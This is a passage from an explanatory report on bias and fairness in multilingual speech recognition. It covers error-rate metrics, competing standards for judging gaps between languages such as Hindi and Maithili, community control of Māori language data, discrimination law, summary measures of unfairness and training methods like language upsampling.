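Whisper's results do suggest that word structure matters, but the choice of error rate may be responsible. Languages that build words from many parts have longer words, which raise the WER. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between a language's average word length and the gap between its WER and CER. Longer words also usually add more percentage points to the WER of a less accurate system. In the earlier example, with 5% of letters wrong, twelve-letter words had a WER about 27 points higher than four-letter words. With 2% wrong, the difference is about 14 points. Whisper was the less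 accurate of the two systems, so word length could affect its scores more even if both systems handled word structure equally well. Repeating the analysis with the CER would show how much of Whisper's apparent sensitivity to word structure remains.

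## When does a gap between languages count as bias?

People can agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether a gap between languages is bias, because they apply different standards. On a parity view, any systematic gap between groups is bias. On a causal view, a gap is bias only if it results from avoidable choices about data, design or testing. On a threshold view, a gap matters only if the service isn't good enough to use in one or more of the languages. On a priority view, a gain for the worst-served speakers counts for more than an equal gain for anyone else.

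One case can test all four. In April 2026, Sarvam Audio got 5.0% of words wrong in Hindi phone calls and 24.8% in Maithili, a related language of northern Bihar and Nepal.

### Equal error rates

The strictest form of the parity view comes from research on text models. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines a model as linguistically fair if its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the same for every language. For speech recognition, Gao's *Improving Multilingual Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) considered comparing groups on matched moments of audio, identical sentences or overall accuracy. Gao chose overall accuracy because it matters most to users and needs no special recordings, even though the groups may not say the same things.

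By either definition, the gap between Hindi and Maithili is bias. Parity is easy to apply in an audit because auditors don't have to find out what caused a gap or what the developers intended. But Sarvam Audio's 1.1-point gap between Hindi and Bengali would also be bias, even though it could come from the choice of clips, and a service that got a quarter of words wrong in every language would count as fair.

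Treating every language the same way in one model doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations* (2021) tested a model that matches pictures with captions. The model did about equally well across languages on individual fairness, which requires similar outputs for similar inputs, but its matching accuracy still differed.

Parity also requires error rates to mean the same thing in each language. Lin and colleagues' survey sets out seven definitions of fairness, one of which is that a measure should relate to what it stands for in the same way in every group. The word error rate fails this test when one language has much longer words than another. The problem is smaller for two languages as closely related as Hindi and Maithili, and scoring alone is unlikely to produce a fivefold gap.

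Bhogale and colleagues, who ran the Indian audit, use more than one standard. They write that a fair model has comparable average error rates across demographic groups, and apply this test to gender, age and income. For languages, they ask which error rates exceed 20%. They also describe a "clear geographic bias", with high error rates in northern Bihar, but don't say whether the bias is the gap itself, its cause or the failure to get error rates down to 20%.

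### Avoidable choices

On the causal view, the gap's origin matters. Lin and colleagues distinguish three ways bias enters a system. Pre-existing bias comes from society, for example the idea that only one variety of a language is correct. Technical bias comes from design choices that seem neutral, such as telephone compression that degrades women's voices more than men's. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in conditions its designers didn't expect, as when they use a model trained on read speech to transcribe conversation.

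All three could contribute to the gap between Hindi and Maithili. The audit can't show which did, because it tested finished systems, not the decisions behind them. But some evidence suggests that much of the gap was avoidable. By August 2026, Bodhan AI's model had an error rate in Maithili at least 11 points below Sarvam Audio's April figure, though changes in scoring may account for some of the difference.

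One developer may not have been able to afford in April what another achieved in August. But testing the system in Maithili and publishing the result would have cost much less than collecting new training data. A developer who sells a service as supporting Maithili without checking how well it works could have avoided that choice, even if the error rate was hard to lower.

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, describe a view that almost reverses the causal one. They divide a language's advantages into those that come from luck and those that come from work. Dutch's resemblance to English is luck, and it makes a model trained on English do better in Dutch than in Japanese. Work is the money and effort people have put into collecting data. If languages deserve the advantages that come from work, a gap is acceptable when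 it is caused by a lack of data but not when it is caused by a language's structure.

The weakness of this argument is that the people who do the work are often not the ones who bear the consequences. Maithili speakers, for example, didn't set speech companies' data budgets. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) cites research on communities that were willing to provide data but couldn't afford to. A shortage of recordings is therefore poor evidence that speakers deserve worse service.

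### Good enough, or better for the worst served

The Hindi service is good enough by the audit's 20% mark, but the Maithili one isn't. Bodhan AI's model meets that mark in every language, so on the threshold view its roughly fourfold gap between Hindi and Chhattisgarhi would no longer matter.

The accuracy a service needs varies with its use, and it may also depend on the accuracy other speakers get. If banks and public offices design their phone lines around a 5% error rate, a caller with a 15% error rate may not get through the menus. In that case, what counts as good enough depends partly on the gap. A service can also fall below the threshold in every language, which would make it inadequate without favouring anyone.

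The priority view is more useful for choosing between systems than for deciding whether one is biased. Choudhury and Deshpande draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the worst off, and recommend choosing the model with the best score in its worst language, a rule known as maximin. One of their examples compares text models that label words by part of speech. Maximin favours MMTE over XLM-R because MMTE scored 43.1% in its worst language and XLM-R scored 15.9%. Their averages across languages were almost the same, at 72.3% for MMTE and 72.6% for XLM-R.

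The choice is harder when languages have different numbers of users. Suppose a service has 40 Hindi users for every Maithili user, and its developer can afford either an update that lowers the Hindi error rate by 1 point or one that lowers the Maithili rate by 5 points, but not both. Added up across users, the gains are 40 for the Hindi update and 5 for the Maithili one, so the Maithili update is better only if a point gained in Maithili counts more than eight times as much as a point gained in Hindi. Under maximin, the Maithili update is better however many Hindi users there are.

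A system can also look fairer under maximin by dropping the language it recognizes least accurately. If Sarvam dropped Maithili, its highest error rate would fall from 24.8% to 20.9%, the rate for Bhojpuri, but Maithili speakers would lose the service. At least five of the 14 systems in the audit didn't offer Maithili. The rule works only if the list of languages is fixed in advance and a missing language counts as a failure.

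### Making Hindi worse

A developer could achieve parity by adding errors to the Hindi transcripts until they were as bad as the Maithili ones. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) show in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods for making machine learning fairer similarly reduce accuracy for the better-served groups, even where this benefits no one else.

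The levelling-down objection is strongest against strict egalitarians, who value only equality. They would have to prefer a society with no public housing to one in which only some people have it. Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can say that levelling down improves equality but makes things worse overall. Another reply is that auditors can use parity to detect problems without making it a goal. They can treat the Hindi–Maithili gap as a sign that something is wrong without wanting Hindi recognition to get worse.

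The first row below shows the actual service, and the others are hypothetical.

| Hindi error rate | Maithili error rate | Parity | 20% threshold | Priority, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 24.8% | Gap of 19.8 points | Maithili fails | |
| 24.8% | 24.8% | No gap | Both fail | Worse |
| 5.0% | 19.0% | Gap of 14.0 points | Both pass | Better |
| 8.0% | 19.0% | Gap of 11.0 points | Both pass | Depends on the weight of Maithili gains |

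The causal view isn't in the table because error rates alone don't show how a gap arose.

The last row isn't levelling down if the loss in Hindi makes the gain in Maithili possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help nobody, and a developer who moves money or model capacity from one language to another may be making a reasonable trade. But the trade doesn't always work. Choudhury and Deshpande cite research in which joint training slightly hurt a text model's best-resourced languages, while the 30% of languages with the least data did worse than they would have without a pre-trained model.

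Narrowing a gap does not always lower overall accuracy, either. When Gao trained a recogniser to reduce differences in accuracy between groups, its average accuracy rose. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice, and instead propose minimum performance levels for every group. This threshold view avoids the levelling-down objection because making recognition of Hindi less accurate would never help Maithili reach the minimum.

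### Difficulty, budgets and speakers of several languages

Some languages may be harder to transcribe than others, and a developer can't be blamed for a difficulty that no reasonable effort would remove. This is a weak defence of a gap between Hindi and Maithili, which are closely related and share a script. Difficulty can raise the cost of a good service, but it doesn't reduce speakers' need for one. It therefore matters on the causal view but much less on the threshold view.

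A limited budget is a stronger defence. Hindi has far more speakers than Maithili, and a small company that spends its money where it will help the most people isn't obviously doing anything wrong. But low demand can be partly a result of poor service, since people stop using tools that misrecognise their speech. A provider's duties also depend on whether people have a choice about using the recogniser. If a government office makes callers speak to one, it owes Maithili speakers a way to be understood, such as human operators for their calls while the recogniser improves.

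Choudhury and Deshpande raise a different problem with treating each language as an entity with a score, as their own analysis does. They acknowledge that if a language stands for its users, only usefulness to those users can show how well a system serves them. Many Maithili speakers also know Hindi, and the audit's results from Bhojpuri-speaking Gorakhpur suggest that recognisers can do well when people from such regions speak Hindi. Someone who can switch languages easily loses less from a poor Maithili service than the 24.8% suggests.

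Not everyone can switch languages, switching takes effort, and it can't help with existing recordings, such as an archive of calls or a family interview. If Maithili speakers always use Hindi with machines, developers will collect fewer Maithili recordings and see less demand for them. Widespread bilingualism is a reason to measure the harm to speakers directly rather than assume there is none.

### Who decides whether to build it?

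Lin and colleagues separate uneven performance from the question of whether anyone should be optimising a task at all. Higher accuracy doesn't make a system fair if it uses a bad measure for a reasonable goal, such as judging job candidates by how fluently they speak, or if the goal itself is objectionable, such as inferring a person's gender from their voice.

Transcription is often useful, but if police used a recogniser to monitor Maithili phone calls, cutting its error rate to 5% would satisfy all four standards but could leave the speakers worse off.

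The best-documented dispute over control concerns Māori. OpenAI trained Whisper on 1,381 hours of Māori speech and 338 hours of Hawaiian. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected to this in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. According to the passages in the Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, they were at first excited about adapting Whisper for Māori and English, but then asked where the recordings came from and inferred that OpenAI had taken them from the web without the right to do so. They argue that the communities the data came from should decide whether it can be used, and for what.

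Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech recogniser, has turned down offers from several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, according to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said that such tools can help to revive Indigenous languages, but he was concerned that an organisation outside the community had released one.

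Once a company has trained a model, a community has little power to remove its language from it. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user posting as mmitchell asked for a version of Whisper retrained without Māori. Another user replied that only OpenAI had the data to do this, and suggested blocking the token that selects Māori. That would prevent Māori transcripts, but the model would still have learned from the Māori recordings.

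Te Hiku Media's work also shows why a community might not accept the recogniser with the lowest error rate. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word error rate of Te Hiku's recogniser fell from 27% to 10% as the team changed the model and expanded the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. One new version lowered the overall error rate but did worse on Far North speech, in which native speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*. It sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

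The team held that version back because it misrepresented the community it was for. They suspected that 930 extra hours of English had weakened the link between the sound *h* and the spelling *wh*. They added about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that mixed languages, which fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further. An outside developer who looked only at the average error rate would probably have released the earlier version.

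A community's control over its recordings can mean accepting a less accurate recogniser. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* quotes researchers who recorded 24 hours of Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language. Community members told them that using the voices of people who had died would be inappropriate, which left 3.46 hours. If a system trained on those remaining hours did worse than one for English, the gap would be bias on a strict parity view but not on a causal view, at least to the extent that it followed from the community's decision. This is a good reason not to define bias as a gap alone.

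*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) argues that developers should respect the wishes of communities that don't want to share data or have their language digitised. Consulting people only after the design is settled may not be enough. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) warns that building speech technology without Indigenous partners can repeat a history of ignoring Indigenous sovereignty.

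A right to refuse does not specify who may exercise it. The Māori data principles in the Open University's case study give collective rights precedence over individual ones in some contexts. A deaf Māori speaker who wants captions now might disagree with an organisation that wants to wait for a locally controlled system. Neither error rates nor a general appeal to "the community" can settle that disagreement. In the Indian audit, 658 Maithili speakers consented to paid recordings, but their consent to a test doesn't show what Maithili speakers in general want.

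### Harms to speakers

The clearest evidence of harm comes from English speakers. *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition*, a 2026 University of Washington thesis, surveyed speakers in four US dialect communities. They described switching to another way of speaking, pronouncing words with exaggerated care and managing their frustration. Some blamed themselves, even though they knew developers had neglected their dialects, and some gave up on the technology.

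Lin and colleagues list more serious consequences, including lost jobs and injured patients. Several of the studies they describe measured an error or a biased score but not its effect on anyone's life.

| Use | Finding | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically scored job interviews | Commercial recognisers are less accurate for second-language speakers | Employers reject suitable candidates |
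| Automated English speaking tests | Scores vary with the test taker's first language | People miss out on admission or scholarships |
| Medical dictation | Error rates are higher for accented speech, and some errors change drug names or doses | Patients get the wrong treatment |

The predicted harms are plausible but may not occur, since a doctor may catch a wrong dose and an employer may read more than the transcript. Mahelona and colleagues also make a prediction when they warn that governments could adapt Whisper to monitor Indigenous groups. Māori recordings, however, have already been used without consent, which is a harm in itself for people who believe a community should control its language data.

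None of this evidence measures how the gap between Hindi and Maithili affects Maithili speakers. Bhogale and colleagues counted errors but didn't follow people who depended on the transcripts. Dictation with a quarter of the words wrong must take time to correct, but nobody has measured how often Maithili speakers switch to Hindi, abandon a service or lose something important because of an error.

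### Language in discrimination law

European law protects people unevenly against discrimination based on language. The EU Charter prohibits such discrimination, along with discrimination based on sex, race and religion, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 21*. But the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so it seldom applies directly to private companies. The EU's more specific non-discrimination directives don't list language separately, according to LawEuro's *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, though the Racial Equality Directive can cover it where it is linked to race or ethnicity. A Maithili speaker relying on that directive would have to show such a link.

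In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. For decades, the government treated poor access for people with limited English as a possible form of national-origin discrimination. An executive order of 2000 required agencies to provide "meaningful access", as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* explains. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that individuals can't sue under Title VI over unintended unequal effects. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* points out that the case didn't decide what access people with limited English are owed.

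The government has since narrowed its position. A 2025 executive order revoked the 2000 order, and Justice Department guidance that July stated that language is not interchangeable with national origin. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Directs Federal Agencies to Minimize Multilingual Services*, the department accepts that language can be a proxy for intentional discrimination but calls such cases "rare". Akerman's *The Department of Justice's Final Rule Eliminates Liability for Disparate Impact Discrimination* reports that the department stopped enforcing its Title VI rules against unintentional effects in December 2025. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own language-access guidance in July 2026, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026).

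The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argues that the 2025 order and guidance apply only to federal agencies and do not change the duties of funding recipients such as state health departments. Under the Justice Department's reading, however, a federally funded hospital whose speech recogniser failed Maithili speakers would violate Title VI only if someone intended to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. This test is much narrower than the causal view, under which careless data collection or a failure to test can be enough.

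## How can many error rates be summed up as a measure of unfairness?

No single number can sum up many error rates as a measure of unfairness. One system may have a lower average error rate while another has a smaller gap between languages, and adding one language to the test can reverse how the two systems compare. Each way of combining the error rates also reflects a different idea of fairness.

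### Seven summaries

Suppose a test covers *L* languages. In the table, $e_l$ is a system's error rate in language *l*, $n_l$ is the number of speakers of that language, $\bar{e}$ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the error rates, and *T* is a threshold such as 20%.

| Summary | Formula | What counts as an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_l e_l$ | Fewer errors overall, with every language counting equally |
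| Worst-language error | $\max_l e_l$ | Fewer errors in the worst-served language |
| Largest gap | $\max_l e_l - \min_l e_l$ | More equal error rates, in percentage points |
| Ratio | $\max_l e_l \,/\, \min_l e_l$ | More equal error rates, in relative terms |
| Coefficient of variation | $s / \bar{e}$ | Less spread across all the languages, relative to the mean |
| Share within a threshold | Languages with $e_l \le T$, divided by *L* | Adequate service in more languages |
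| Speaker-weighted mean | $\sum_l n_l e_l \,/\, \sum_l n_l$ | Fewer errors overall, with every speaker counting equally |

The worst-language error fits the priority view. The gap, the ratio and the coefficient of variation fit the parity view, and the share within a threshold fits the threshold view. The two means do not measure how errors are spread across languages.

Shi and colleagues report the error rate on each system's worst language, to encourage research that leaves no language behind. But this measure depends on a single language, whose recordings or transcripts may be faulty. Chen and colleagues, who ran the ML-SUPERB 2.0 competition, instead used the average error rate on each system's 15 worst languages.

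Most of the parity measures have a different weakness, which is that they ignore a system's overall accuracy, as Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) point out in *DEPART*. In the competition's baseline tests, the model XLSR-53 had the lowest standard deviation across languages, at 19.4 points, against 25.2 for XEUS. But it's hard to see who would be better off with XLSR-53, because XEUS had a lower mean character error rate (40.2% against 51.9%) and a lower average in its 15 worst languages (82.5% against 92.8%).

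### One comparison, two verdicts

These are April 2026 scores from Voice of India, the audit of Indian phone calls by Bhogale and colleagues:

| System | Hindi | Tamil | Telugu | Maithili | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 15.7% | 21.9% | 25.6% | 18.4% |
| Indic Conformer | 8.2% | 19.9% | 23.7% | 24.7% | 35.4% |

The next table sums up the error rates, first without Bhojpuri and then with it. The speaker counts come from *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022): 691.6 million for Hindi, 94.5 million for Telugu, 76.6 million for Tamil and 14.3 million for Maithili. India's census counts Bhojpuri as Hindi, so the last two columns move 50 million speakers from Hindi to Bhojpuri.

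| Summary | Gemini, four languages | Indic Conformer, four languages | Gemini, five languages | Indic Conformer, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.3% | 19.1% | 17.5% | 22.4% |
| Worst-language error | 25.6% | 24.7% | 25.6% | 35.4% |
| Largest gap | 19.6 points | 16.5 points | 19.6 points | 27.2 points |
| Ratio | 4.27 | 3.01 | 4.27 | 4.32 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
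| Languages within 20% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Speaker-weighted mean | 8.9% | 11.2% | 9.6% | 12.7% |

Across four languages, Gemini has the better averages, but Indic Conformer has the better worst case, gap, ratio and coefficient of variation. Its gap is smaller partly because it does worse than Gemini in Hindi. Its lead in the worst case is only 0.9 points and comes from Maithili, where people made the reference transcripts by correcting Indic Conformer's drafts.

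Gemini is ahead on all seven measures when Bhojpuri is included. An auditor who followed the census could reasonably leave Bhojpuri out, so the verdict partly depends on whether Bhojpuri counts as a language.

Using more languages doesn't settle which system does better. Thirteen of the audit's 15 languages are among the 22 "scheduled" languages that India officially recognises. On those 13, Gemini has a slightly better mean error rate (16.2% against 16.7%) and worst case (25.6% against 26.0%), but Indic Conformer has a smaller gap (17.9 points against 19.6) and keeps its error rate within 20% in nine languages, compared with Gemini's eight. Adding the other two languages, Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, puts Gemini ahead on every measure again.

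### Absolute and relative gaps

Suppose a system gets 40% of words wrong in one language and 20% in another, and an update lowers these rates to 20% and 8%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5. Roll and Graham found that as Whisper models grew larger, the gap in error rates between native and non-native English speakers also shrank while the ratio rose.

The absolute gap is probably the better measure for someone correcting dictation. Speakers of the first language now have 20 fewer errors to fix in every 100 words, and speakers of the second have 12 fewer.

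The ratio also depends on whether we count wrong words or right ones. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80% in one of the two languages and from 80% to 92% in the other, so the ratio of accuracies falls from 1.33 to 1.15. The coefficient of variation has the same problem. Gemini's is 0.43 for error rates in the four languages above, but only 0.09 for accuracy, because the same spread is divided by a much larger mean.

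Absolute and relative gaps can also move in opposite directions in practice. In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) tested Dutch recognisers on read speech from children, teenagers, older adults and two groups of non-native speakers, and compared the results with those for native adults reading the news. Adding altered copies of the training recordings reduced the native adults' word error rate from 9.5% to 6.9% and the other groups' average from 40.0% to 37.2%. The absolute gap narrowed slightly, from 30.5 to 30.3 percentage points, but it grew from 3.2 to 4.4 times the native adults' rate.

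Patel and colleagues recommend a relative measure of bias alongside the median and standard deviation of the error rates. A relative measure alone would show only that bias had worsened, even though four of the five groups had lower error rates than before.

Their results also show that the gap between groups can be small when a model does badly for all of them. Before fine-tuning, the small Whisper model got 54% of words wrong in native adults' phone conversations and about 56% in the other groups' conversations with a machine. Fine-tuning on Dutch lowered these rates to 23% and 49%, but widened the gap from 2 points to 26.

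### Measuring a system against its rivals

A low score in a language may reflect a hard test or a language that every model handles badly. To separate these effects from a model's own weaknesses, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, fit a statistical model to the scores of many text models on many tests:

$$s_{l,t,m} = \mu + \alpha_l + \beta_t + u_m + \varepsilon_{l,t,m}$$

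Here $s_{l,t,m}$ is the score of model *m* in language *l* on test *t*, and μ is a baseline. The next three terms are the effects of the language, the test and the model, and ε is what remains. An average model's expected score is $PP_{l,t} = \mu + \alpha_l + \beta_t$, which Hu and colleagues call the performance potential. They derive three metrics from it:

- The performance realisation ratio is $s_{l,t,m} / PP_{l,t}$. A ratio above 1 means that the model beats the average for that language and test.
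- CV-PRR is the coefficient of variation of one model's ratios. It is low when the model is about equally far above or below average everywhere.
- Language potential is $\mu + \alpha_l$ plus the mean of the test effects. It estimates how well an average model would do in the language on an average test.

Language potential is useful when languages are tested on different datasets. Haitian Creole appeared in only one of the 11 datasets, an easy one, so its average score ranked 10th among 53 languages, but its language potential ranked 34th. Speech recognition has the same problem with languages tested only on New Testament readings.

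Hu and colleagues define a fair model as one that lets every language reach its potential, given current resources. They found that a better model isn't always fairer in this sense. GPT-4 had a higher mean ratio of performance to potential than the much older mT5-Base (1.07 versus 0.98), but its ratios also varied more across languages (a CV-PRR of 0.23 versus 0.18).

"Potential" is a misleading name for what is only the average score of the models in the sample. If every model is poor in Maithili, the expected score is low, and a model with a poor result still counts as having reached its potential. CV-PRR therefore shows whether a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from those of the other models, not whether it serves all languages equally well.

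These metrics treat higher scores as better, so applying them to speech also requires deciding how to handle error rates, for which higher is worse. Error rates can be converted to accuracy (100% minus the error rate), but this choice can reverse the result. In the Indian audit, the eight systems that covered every language had average error rates of 13.7% in Hindi and 38.5% in Maithili.

| Sarvam Audio compared with the average of the eight | Hindi | Maithili |
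|---|---|---|
| Ratio of accuracies (higher is better) | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Ratio of error rates (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.64 |

By accuracy, Sarvam Audio beats the average by more in Maithili. By error rate, it beats the average by more in Hindi.

Accuracy also becomes negative when the error rate exceeds 100%, as GPT-4o mini Transcribe's did in Gujarati. Fitting the model to raw error rates instead can predict an error rate below zero for an easy language on an easy test, because the model adds up the effects. Fitting it to the logarithm of the error rate would avoid both problems.

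*Dissecting Sensitivity to Training Language in Self-Supervised Speech Learning* (2026) uses a simpler version for speech. It divides a system's error rate on each dataset by a baseline system's, averages the ratios within each language, and then takes the coefficient of variation across languages. Dividing by the baseline makes it possible to combine word error rates for English with character error rates for Japanese and Chinese. But if the baseline is unusually weak in one language, every other system will seem strong in that language.

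The formula also has no term for a model being unusually bad in one language, which Uppadhyay and colleagues criticise. Such cases are common in speech recognition. For example, Whisper often writes Malayalam in the wrong script but has no such trouble with Tamil. The formula includes these failures in ε, along with random noise. Hu and colleagues accept that a richer statistical model would be better, but say that too few benchmarks publish results by language.

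### Counting speakers or languages

The mean gives Maithili as much weight as Hindi, while the speaker-weighted mean gives Hindi 48 times as much. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a family of measures that includes both extremes and everything between them. Each language has a utility $u_l$, which is its score divided by the best possible score, and a demand that depends on its number of speakers:

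$$d_l^{(\tau)} = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{k} n_k^{\tau}}, \qquad M_\tau = \sum_l d_l^{(\tau)} u_l$$

Every language counts equally when τ is 0, and every speaker counts equally when τ is 1. At τ = 0.5, Hindi has about seven times the weight of Maithili. $M_\tau$ is 1 if every language has perfect technology and 0 if no language has any.

Blasi and colleagues applied the measure to translation, speech synthesis and other tasks, but not to speech recognition. For speech synthesis, where a lower distortion score is better, they set the worst observed language to 0 and the best to 1. This would be a poor choice for error rates, because the worst language would score 0 even if its transcripts were usable. A simpler definition of utility is one minus the error rate, with a minimum of zero. The results below use this definition for Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Maithili. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 doesn't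 support Maithili, so its utility for that language is zero.

| System | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.827 | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Indic Conformer | 0.809 | 0.853 | 0.888 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 0.622 | 0.798 | 0.880 |

Perfect Maithili transcripts would add less than 0.02 to ElevenLabs' score at τ = 1, but 0.25 at τ = 0. A company that weighted languages only by their number of speakers (τ = 1) would have little reason to support a small language.

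The parameter τ determines how much each language's errors count, not how much inequality matters. Whatever its value, $M_\tau$ is a weighted average, so a large enough gain in Hindi can always make up for a loss in Maithili. The measure also assumes that usefulness rises in proportion to the score, which Blasi and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. Another problem is that Khanuja and colleagues add together first-, second- and third-language speakers, so a Maithili speaker who also knows Hindi is counted in both languages.

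### Gaps that arise by chance

The largest gap between measured error rates tends to overstate the true gap, even when the scoring is perfect. Each rate comes from a limited sample, and taking the highest and lowest tends to select the languages whose rates were most distorted by chance. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which studies text moderation, gives the example of ten language varieties that all have a true error rate of 10%. The expected gap between the best and worst is 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per variety, and still 4.6 points with 400.

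In speech tests, the gap that chance alone can produce between languages depends mostly on the number of speakers. If speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, ten equally well-served languages with 35 speakers each would show an average gap of about 8 points between the best and worst. The Indian audit has at least 320 speakers per language, so chance would produce a gap of about 3 points across its 15 languages. Gemini's 19.6-point gap is far larger, but Indic Conformer's 0.9-point lead in Maithili could be due to chance.

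Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the gap, the ratio, the variance and several similar measures all overstate differences for this reason. For the variance, they can calculate the excess exactly:

$$E[V_{\text{observed}}] = V_{\text{true}} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_l \sigma_l^2$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the standard error of the score in language *l*. Subtracting the average squared standard error removes the excess.

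A confidence interval for the result is harder to calculate. The usual method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the data at random and recalculates the measure each time. This adds sampling noise a second time, so the correction has to be roughly twice as large. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 cases each and real differences between the groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance contained the true value only 15% of the time, compared with 95% with the doubled correction.

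### What should an audit report?

An audit should fix its list of languages in advance, because leaving out a hard one can improve both a system's average and its worst case. On Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, Gemini's average error rate is 14.5% and ElevenLabs's is 17.0%. But Gemini's average over four languages is 17.3%, which makes it look worse than ElevenLabs's average over three. A fair comparison needs each system's average over the languages both support, and a separate count of the languages each lacks.

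A measure of unfairness should also distinguish unsupported languages from untested ones. Khanuja and colleagues measured inequality across 23 languages with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when only one language scores above 0. They gave untested languages a score of 0. On one reasoning task, which had tests in only three of the languages, the coefficient was 0.87 or 0.88 for all the main models. Three equal scores and 20 zeros would give 0.87, so the result comes almost entirely from the missing tests rather than from the models.

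For the languages it does test, an audit should publish:

- the error rate in every language, the scoring rules, and the numbers of speakers and recordings. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging each person's recordings first and then averaging across people, so that a few talkative speakers don't dominate.
- an interval for each error rate, based on differences between speakers. The interval for the worst-served language matters most.
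- the largest gap beside the gap that chance would produce. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends estimating the second figure by shuffling results between languages many times while keeping each language's sample size fixed. For speech, this means moving all of a person's recordings together.
- the gap in percentage points and as a ratio, next to the mean, so that readers can see whether a narrower gap came from better service or worse.
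- any speaker weights, with results for more than one value of τ.

When two systems have similar scores, the auditor should compare them speaker by speaker on the same recordings. This removes much of the noise, because a mumbling speaker or a bad phone line affects both systems. Patel and colleagues would also interview users, since there is no correct answer to measure bias against, and only users can judge how much a gap in accuracy matters to them.

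## Can a different training objective narrow the gap?

A different training objective can narrow the gap, but often partly by reducing accuracy on better-served languages. CTC-DRO, a method designed to narrow the gap, cut the error rate for the worst-served language by about a fifth in a typical test. But in the tests with the least training data, it raised the error rate for more than half of the languages. The simpler method of training more often on low-resource languages has worked on far more languages, with less loss of accuracy on others.

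### Showing some languages more often

If a model draws its training recordings at random, it meets a language with 1,000 hours 100 times as often as one with 10 hours. Upsampling reduces that imbalance. For Omnilingual ASR, Keren and colleagues drew each language with probability

$$p_l \propto \left(\frac{n_l}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $n_l$ is the amount of transcribed speech in language *l*, *N* is the total, and β is between 0 and 1. At β = 1 nothing changes. At β = 0.25 the larger language appears only about three times as often as the smaller one, and at β = 0 they appear equally often. The researchers applied the same formula, with a separate exponent, to the collections that the recordings come from.

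They trained a billion-parameter model with a CTC decoder under seven combinations of the two exponents. The table gives character error rates (CERs) for three of them. "Uniform" means both exponents are 0, and "moderate" means 0.5 for collections and 0.25 for languages.

| Test | No upsampling | Moderate | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages with under 10 hours | 26.4% | 23.1% | 21.1% |
| Languages with 10 to 50 hours | 8.1% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
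| Languages with over 50 hours | 6.8% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| New Testament readings | 6.1% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| New spontaneous recordings | 29.3% | 26.1% | 24.1% |
| Common Voice | 21.3% | 16.4% | 17.7% |
| FLEURS | 11.2% | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| Babel, a noisier collection | 28.7% | 25.4% | 27.6% |
| Audiobooks in eight languages | 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

Uniform sampling narrowed the gap between the languages with the least and the most data from 19.7 points to 14.9, and both groups improved. It also lowered the average error rate in all 14 language groupings. The Indo-European average fell from 17.3% to 13.2% and the Dravidian average from 14.1% to 13.2%, which closed a 3-point gap. However, the Dravidian average is uncertain by 7 to 9 points in either direction. The error rate rose by about a fifth, from a very low level, for the eight languages with audiobooks.

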